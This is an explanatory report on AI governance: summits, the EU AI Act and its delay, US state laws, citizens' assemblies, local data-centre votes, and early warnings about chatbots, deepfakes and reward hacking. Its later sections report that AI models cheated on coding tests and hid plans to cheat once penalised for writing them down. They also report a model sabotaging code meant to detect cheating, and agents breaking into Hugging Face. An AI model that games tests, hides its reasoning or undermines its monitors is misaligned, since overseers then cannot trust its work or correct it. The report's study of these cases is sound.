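| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 |

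None of the meetings could delay a release, and none of the models in the table was on an agenda for approval. The American government could delay one, and by the summer of 2026 it had put Anthropic's Fable 5 on hold. Tanner and colleagues report that many countries in an American-led technology partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Less than three months after the Geneva Dialogue, Anthropic and OpenAI had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and the first GPT-6 models.

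Release dates also don't account for risks that arise before a launch. For example, the OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face were still in testing.

The time between summits has grown. Less than seven months separated Bletchley from Seoul, and a year separated Paris from New Delhi. The next summit will come 16 months after New Delhi. If the UN panel's estimate of doubling every four to seven months holds, the amount of software work AI agents can do will have grown five- to sixteenfold by then.

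The next event is the second UN Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The scientific panel plans to have its first full report ready by then. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue is mandated only through this session, so governments will have to decide whether to continue it.

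Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the European laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates plans to host in 2028.

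Swiss officials have invited governments, businesses, researchers and civil society to hold consultations before the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) describes one early call for written ideas, which had drawn 55 responses by April 2026. The call's organisers published the main themes without naming who made any comment, so readers cannot tell which proposals came from companies and which came from the people their products affect.

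## Consultations on laws, citizens' assemblies and local votes, 2020 to 2026

Legislatures, unlike the summits, can stop a company from releasing a model, and between 2020 and 2026 the European Union and several American states passed laws on AI. Most of the people who commented on those laws represented an organisation or were already interested in the subject. Governments, universities and AI companies also recruited ordinary residents to discuss AI, but none of them promised to follow the residents' recommendations.

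### The EU's AI Act

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a white paper on regulating AI and invited anyone to answer an online questionnaire by 14 June. The Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) counts 1,215 contributions. The Commission later reported that 406 came from individuals, in a union of about 450 million people.

The Commission held the consultation before drafting a law, so respondents could say whether they wanted one at all. The questionnaire was still open when OpenAI described GPT-3. Answers differed greatly between types of respondent.

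| Share in favour | Citizens | Civil society | Business and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new law on AI | 56% | 46% | 19% |
| A ban on remote biometric identification in public places | 55% | 29% | 4% |

Remote biometric identification means identifying people in a crowd from a distance, for example by their faces or the way they walk. Among businesses, 41 per cent of small and medium-sized firms saw a need for a new law, compared with only 11 per cent of large ones. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analysed 505 of the responses and found that businesses wanted looser rules than other organisations did, especially in countries with a strong AI industry.

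In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing, and added no rules for most others. It barred the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but with exceptions such as searching for missing children, so the citizens who had asked for a new law got only part of the ban that most of them wanted.

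The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, which works badly for a language model that can write both poems and computer programs. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces a definition of general-purpose AI to a text that the French government proposed in 2022, when it chaired the Council, where the member governments negotiate. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, so its provisions on general-purpose AI can hardly have been a response to ChatGPT. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) is therefore only partly right that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes.

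But the Council had put off the difficult question of how the requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), a later measure would specify this after a consultation and an impact assessment. The European Parliament wrote duties for these models into its own version in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own AI companies. The negotiators agreed to binding duties on 9 December, after three days of talks.

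Under the final text of the Act, which Parliament approved in March 2024, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The 2020 questionnaire had not covered any of this. Outsiders had more say over the details, which the Commission left to a voluntary code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code lists loss of control as one of the risks that developers of the largest models must assess. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025,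 about three weeks before the duties took effect. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

### Reopening the Act before it applied

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission explained that the European standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies can follow to comply.

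The Commission gave people four weeks to comment this time, compared with almost 17 in 2020. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission also made no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical. Several business representatives asked for a new timetable, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for one. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, wanted fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which the Commission had proposed only as the latest possible dates. The final law uses those dates.

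The European Parliament passed the law simplifying EU rules on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law firm Cooley (2026) says it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the change |
|---|---|---|
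| Banned uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups including Amnesty International, argues that the European Commission relied heavily on talks with industry and turned the period before a law applies into a second chance to lobby against it. The groups wanted the Commission to help companies prepare by publishing guidance on schedule and funding regulators properly.

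The missing standards were a real problem, because a company can't easily meet a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But the delay also rewards companies for selling early. EDRi points out that a system put on the market before the new date may permanently escape the full high-risk requirements unless the company substantially modifies it. The campaigners did save one safeguard, the public registration of systems that are used in a high-risk area but that the companies themselves judge not to be high-risk. The Commission had wanted to drop this requirement. The final law keeps it but requires less information.

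Most of the rules on high-risk uses will apply last, seven and a half years after the public commented on such uses in 2020. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models late, without a public questionnaire, and those duties have applied since August 2025.

### Federal comments and state laws in America

Congress passed no comparable law, and the federal government mostly consulted on plans. On 6 February 2025, less than three weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's order, the White House asked for comments on what to put in an AI Action Plan. By 15 March it had received 10,068, more than sixty times as many as in 2016.

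The plan, published on 23 July, contained more than 90 proposed measures. They included faster permits for data centres, support for exports of American AI, and an instruction to agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. OpenAI had asked for help with all three. The plan also included support for government tests of frontier models for national security risks and for research on controlling AI systems, which Anthropic and several safety groups had wanted.

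Artists and writers got less of what they asked for. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians had signed a letter against letting companies train AI on copyrighted work without permission. The plan did not mention copyright, and on the day of its launch Trump said that companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. The companies' comments may not have been decisive, since the administration already wanted much of what they asked for and the plan did not explain how the comments had affected it.

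*Lost in Translation* (2025) compares government calls for comment on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Individuals sent 161 of the Australian responses, or 36 per cent. In each country less than 1 per cent of the population took part, and the paper concludes that officials did little to publicise the calls or respond to the comments. Officials are right not to count comments as votes, but they could still say which arguments they rejected and why.

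California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andrew Ng opposed it. Both chambers passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

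Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft, took public comments and recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

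New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the signed version did not include the prohibition. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

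Twice, after public debate and before such models existed, state legislatures voted to ban the release of dangerous AI models. Each time, the governor kept the ban out of law under pressure from the industry. The laws that were enacted mostly required developers to inform the public and the state. States also had to defend their right to regulate AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

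### Residents chosen by lot

Belgium and Switzerland held citizens' assemblies on AI. The University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" in spring 2026, but most participants had a professional interest in the subject.

| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Foreign ministry | EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne | University of Edinburgh |
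| Date | February to April 2024 | November 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Participants | 60 | 40 | 99 |
| Selection | By lot, from 16,000 invitations | Weighted draw from 177 volunteers | From government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the public |
| Length | Six days | Four days | One day |
| Result | Nine "key messages" | 20 proposals | Recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments |

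Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the EU (Agence Europe, *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The 60 members met for three weekends, saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and chose their own themes. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), they wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and they wanted people to stay involved in its decisions. They also warned that monopolies held by a few companies could endanger democracy.

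The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, since negotiators had reached their deal eleven weeks before its first weekend and Parliament approved the deal between the first weekend and the second. A statement published by Press Club Brussels (2024) acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act, particularly over the environment and deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings. The EU did ban sexual deepfakes two years later, but after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok. The panel's members had asked for a follow-up to their work and were surprised by how little interest the Belgian media showed in it.

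Participants' average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" also rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of five, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers took this as evidence that panels transform attitudes. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, point instead to the choice of speakers. They report that its more than 40 experts came largely from universities, consultancies and business, and included no critical voices from trade unions or digital rights groups. After participants had been quite critical in the early sessions, the organisers changed their choice of speakers for the last one to "re-balance" the mood.

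Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that it made existing policy look as if the public had chosen it. The term is probably too harsh a description of everyone's motives, and technology companies would hardly have written the messages about monopolies. But their account makes the rise in trust hard to interpret, because people might feel reassured after hearing balanced evidence or after hearing mostly from people who like the technology.

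The Swiss assembly has a better record on selection. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend all four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents. The organisers therefore weighted the draw by age, sex, education and political views, which reduced the share of graduates from 49 to 37.5 per cent, but they could not correct for the nine in ten people who did not reply.

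The 40 members proposed a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by people. They wrote in their preamble that AI should be a "good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on how far it can make decisions by itself. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the proposals specifically addressed that danger.

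Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But an EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture, and the assembly recommended long-term funding for AI research, citing EPFL as its first example. Although the members may well have thought of that themselves, an organiser with nothing to gain would have avoided doubts about its influence.

The Swiss exercise was better timed than the Belgian one. The Swiss government had decided in February 2025 to prepare AI legislation and planned to publish a draft for consultation by the end of 2026, so the proposals arrived while officials were still drafting the law. Officials have no duty to answer the proposals, which EPFL describes only as a basis for further discussion.

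The Edinburgh participants' main recommendation to the British government was a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

### Should assemblies decide technical questions?

The Belgian organisers kept the workings of AI out of the discussion because they thought technical details would soon be out of date and that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". As a result, the panel's messages were broad, and some members felt they knew too little about the economic questions to say anything definite.

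Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues for a similar but more precise division of labour. An assembly could decide how much risk society should accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they behaved properly. Experts would work out what had gone wrong in a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialised knowledge, and because telling 40 or 60 people how a dangerous system works could be dangerous.

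This argument is convincing for incidents. If an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, nobody should wait for two weekends of discussion. It is less convincing for slower decisions that look technical but involve a judgement about values. Engineers can count the operations used to train a model, but they cannot calculate how much risk justifies extra tests. Europe's missing standards raise the same issue, because someone has to decide how many qualified applicants a recruitment program may wrongly reject. If residents leave every question involving numbers to experts, they also leave them these value judgements, and many of the experts work for the companies concerned.

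The Cambridge review board of 1976 is some evidence that residents can do more, since the council turned the board's safety conditions into law. But the board met for four months, and no AI panel has had that much time or such a definite question, so the Belgian and Swiss results can't show what residents would achieve with both.

Longer training would not remove the organisers' influence. Members who are new to a subject depend on the people who choose the speakers, and the more technical the subject, the harder it is for them to notice a missing viewpoint. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has a more basic objection, which Petit and Oleart quote: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Everyone who did not take part would have to defer to people they did not elect and whose discussions they did not hear.

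Lafont's objection is strong against assemblies that make binding decisions, but much weaker if the assembly publishes its reasons and an elected body must accept its recommendations or explain in public why not. The Living Library describes designs from Connected by Data, including an assembly that would review AI summits and scientific reports. This would give residents technical evidence without making them produce it. Such a review would be more useful than another set of key messages if an elected body had to respond to it.

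### Companies that asked the public

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winner asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to difficult personal questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It looked for values that people on different sides could share. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for now.

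In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers from its models, and compared their choices with its Model Spec. It changed the document where it found disagreements persuasive and explained why it rejected other suggestions, which was a fuller response than the White House gave its 10,068 commenters.

Anthropic trains Claude using a written set of principles that it calls a "constitution". In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a second constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more weight on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each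 version. The two were about equally capable, but the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests.

Unlike any government panel before it, this experiment let participants' conclusions directly shape a working AI system. The company did not release that system as a product, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. Its own staff led the writing of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. Participants mostly voted on short statements on their own, without having to argue with anyone. Like OpenAI's exercises, this one covered only how a chatbot should behave.

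### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, some American voters decided local ballot measures about data centres, which are warehouses of computers that train and run AI models and do other computing. Data centres can use as much electricity as a city. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, most of which would restrict construction in some way. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly every one. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

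These voters had more direct influence over a project than any residents on the AI panels. Like the Cambridge council in 1976, a town that controls land or permits can refuse a building before it opens, and a company must comply with a binding vote. The question was also easy to understand, and voters could answer it without a forecast.

Few people in the local votes on data centres seem to have been voting about the risks of AI itself. Opponents mainly cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution. These votes may not reflect people's views of AI, since someone who loves ChatGPT might still not want a data centre next door, and someone who fears extinction from AI might accept one for the tax revenue. A ballot measure also doesn't require anyone to hear evidence or listen to the other side, so the campaigns may have involved a great deal of deliberation or very little.

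The votes also have limited reach, because a company that loses in one town can look for another, and the model it trains there will be available in both. If enough towns refuse, construction will take longer and become more expensive, which could slow AI development without anyone having decided that it should. The Edinburgh participants had made a different proposal, which would give residents some of the money but no power to refuse a data centre. Every new commercial data centre in Scotland would set up a trust to share its benefits with the community around it.

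## Warnings that drew little response

A ballot must produce a result and a consultation has a closing date, but the people with the power to act on a published warning can ignore it for decades. Some of the clearest warnings about AI were ignored. A list of them can mislead, though, because people remember the warnings that came true. The fear that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections is a useful comparison because it drew an unusually large response and did not come true.

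### Attachment to chatbots

In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) a program that could hold a typed conversation. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, took the sentence apart and rearranged the pieces. It could respond to "It seems that you hate me" by dropping the opening words, swapping the pronouns and asking what made the user think so, even though it had no information about hatred. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question without seeming ignorant.

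Weizenbaum published these workings to dispel the program's "aura of magic". Some users had been very hard to convince that they were not typing to a person. He concluded that a program could easily create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgement, and added that "a certain danger lurks there".

Weizenbaum first worried about people who make important decisions based on a computer's output. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he intended ELIZA as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, not as a chatbot. His worry about emotional attachment came later, as his two accounts of one incident show. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum told the story to show how well the illusion worked. In his book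 *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he retold it as a warning that a very short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The evidence was thin. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) could not establish who the secretary was, and it found that Weizenbaum had tidied up his most famous sample conversation before publishing it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote a hostile review of the book. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum complained that McCarthy attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that a patient treated by a computer would learn to see himself as an object. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), an MIT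 colleague who signed as BEN wrote that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" obscured some important concerns.

Nobody was selling such a program in 1976, so there was nothing for a regulator to do. The AI panel of 2008–09 and the Montreal workshops both returned to the subject, but neither had any power over a product. By 2024 millions of people were using companion apps, and researchers at one of the leading developers set out the danger much more exactly than Weizenbaum had. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long report mostly by Google staff, described how attachment could turn into dependence:

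- People respond to human-like behaviour involuntarily, even when they know they are using a machine.
- A developer that wants people to keep using its assistant has reason to make it agreeable, and language models already tend to repeat a user's opinions back.
- Someone who gets used to a companion that never resists may withdraw from people who do.
- The relationship is one-sided, because a user's anger or disappointment cannot hurt the assistant, while the assistant can influence the user.

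They recommended that developers not deliberately create dependence, for instance by having an assistant tell users it had missed them, and that developers be strictest about this with children and lonely people. They also wanted tests for dependence. One of their footnotes mentions a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after long exchanges with a chatbot named Eliza about his fears for the environment.

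OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published in August 2024, lists "emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks" among the subjects that more than 100 outside testers explored. According to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact*, a news report on the card, OpenAI had seen testers use language that suggested they were forming connections with the model. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* quotes the company's view that such relationships might benefit lonely people but could affect healthy relationships. OpenAI promised more study, but emotional reliance was not among the four categories on the scorecard that decided whether it could release a model. The text version of GPT-4o had already been public since May when the card appeared.

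News coverage gave comparatively little attention to over-reliance on AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 12,385 articles on AI's negative effects, from six countries, into seven kinds of risk. Over-reliance and loss of human agency were the least covered, appearing in 9.3 per cent of articles, while malicious use appeared in 31 to 39 per cent, depending on the country. The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, and the sorting was least accurate for over-reliance, but these limitations can't explain so large a gap. The sample ends in October 2024, when the subject reached the courts.

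### The lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. The company's founders had worked on LaMDA at Google and left after Google declined to release such a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

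Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had encouraged his dependence on it and discussed methods of suicide with him. By then, OpenAI had known for a year that people were growing attached to the model. The company denied responsibility, but on the day of the suit it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls within five weeks.

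In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, even these small shares each come to about 1.2 million people a week. The estimates do not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people already in distress may turn to it.

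California passed a law the same month requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

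The limited response to Weizenbaum over sixty years is easier to excuse than the limited response to warnings made in 2024. He predicted neither these deaths nor companies that would profit from attachment, and his remedy, that nobody should build a mechanical therapist, would also have ruled out any benefit to lonely people. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues and OpenAI described the risk in a product already on sale, but the main restrictions on children's use came only after parents had sued.

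### Fake voices and faces

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, campaign groups and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which covered about the next five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. Their examples included phishing messages written automatically for each victim, calls in a copied voice, and realistic videos of politicians saying things they never said. They wanted researchers to consider misuse before publishing and a wider range of people to join the discussion.

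The report was widely read and influenced OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, and most of its forecasts held up well. But its focus on politics drew attention away from the people deepfakes were already hurting. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornography made without the subject's consent, nearly always of women. The United States did not make publishing such images a federal crime until May 2025, in a law that also requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

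American regulators acted much faster on one narrow political use. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1991 law against artificial voices in unsolicited calls covered voices made with AI. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

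In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI in political advertisements, but it never adopted the rule, and the Federal Election Commission declined to write its own. About twenty states had laws on political deepfakes by autumn 2024, and a federal judge struck down two of California's in 2025.

AI-made advertising became ordinary in the midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns and groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count that Nieman Lab reported that month. About nine-tenths of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Fortune reported in October that many uses were harmless, such as replacing stock footage, but that one advertisement fabricated a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. More than 70 per cent of the 220 videos that the Wesleyan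 Media Project had found by 11 October did not disclose the use of AI. The 2018 report had been mainly about malicious attackers, but by 2026 openly funded campaigns were using the same techniques, and in much of the country no rule required them to disclose it.

### The elections that deepfakes did not decide

More than half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. That January the World Economic Forum, after surveying about 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and warned that they could disrupt elections. Many commentators pointed to Slovakia, where a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing electoral fraud had spread two days before the September 2023 vote, which his party lost. In February 2024 twenty technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content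 in elections.

Researchers then counted what had appeared:

| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockwell (2024), for the Alan Turing Institute in London | Elections in Britain, France and the European Union | 27 AI-made items spread widely, with no sign that they changed a result |
| Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* | Cases from around the world collected by *Wired* | Half had no deceptive intent |
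| Meta (2024) | Misinformation about politics on its own platforms during major elections | Less than 1 per cent was made with AI |

Kapoor and Narayanan added that people could have produced most of the deceptive half cheaply without AI, by editing a video or mislabelling an old one. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, but its finding agrees with the others.

These counts cover only what circulated, and a single fake might still matter in a close race. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring the effect. Some of its 5,750 American participants saw a deepfake video of an invented scandal about a senator, while others got the story as audio or text. The video convinced people no more often than the other versions. False text was already common, so convincing video added less than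 the warnings had assumed.

The prediction that deepfakes would decide elections was wrong for 2024. The people who made it had mostly reasoned from what the technology could do, without asking how voters make up their minds. Precautions may also have helped. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. But anyone determined to deceive could use other tools that did not refuse, so refusals can hardly be the whole explanation.

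Debate about AI and elections had concentrated on fake images when *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversation alone could influence voters. Americans discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of campaign advertisements. The effect in a real campaign is probably smaller, because the participants had agreed to the conversation and few voters would agree to talk to an opponent's chatbot.

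### Passing the test without doing the task

In June 2016 six researchers, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the five problems it described was "reward hacking", in which a system trained to maximize a score may raise it without doing the job the score was meant to measure. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes instead of cleaning. Wiener had made the general point in 1960, but the 2016 paper described it in terms engineers could test.

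An example appeared within months, when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

The warning was addressed to other researchers, who took it up with enthusiasm. People outside the field treated it as a collection of funny stories until companies began to sell AI that writes software. Developers train such models partly on whether their code passes automatic tests, the kind of score the 2016 paper had described. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster, but it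 found and submitted the answer that the grading software had already calculated. On another set of tasks, where models could not see how METR would score them, the rate was below 1 per cent. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no each time, so misunderstanding the instructions cannot explain the cheating.

Two studies from the companies suggest why this matters beyond bad code. In March 2025 OpenAI's researchers found that a model penalised for writing down its plans to cheat stopped writing them down but kept cheating. In November Anthropic's researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tests and found that it then misbehaved in other ways it had not been trained to. In 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model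 during training that the shortcuts were allowed. They took this as a sign that it had been generalising from the idea that it was doing something wrong. The model was experimental, but METR later judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had mainly been trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

Commercial pressure produced a partial response. Customers disliked code that passed its tests but did not work, and in May 2025 Anthropic advertised its new models as 65 per cent less likely to take such shortcuts than its previous model. Customers are much less likely to notice when a model games a safety test, and before the summer of 2026 no law specified how developers should guard against this.

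### The staff letters of 2024

Some of the people best placed to judge these risks had signed agreements not to criticise their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign its exit agreement, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future systems, resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023.

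On 17 May the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose their shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Within a week OpenAI had released former employees from the promise and said it would not take anyone's shares. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 4 June 2024. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that concerned them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that barred criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, a regulator and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed.

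OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October, and California included whistleblower protection in SB 53 the following year, so the letter did fairly well for a request with thirteen signatures. A right to warn makes it safer for employees to speak, but it does not oblige anyone to act on what they say. Leike's complaint that the company was giving too little effort to controlling much more capable systems fared worse, because no outsider could check it or order the company to act on it.

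### Why some warnings worked

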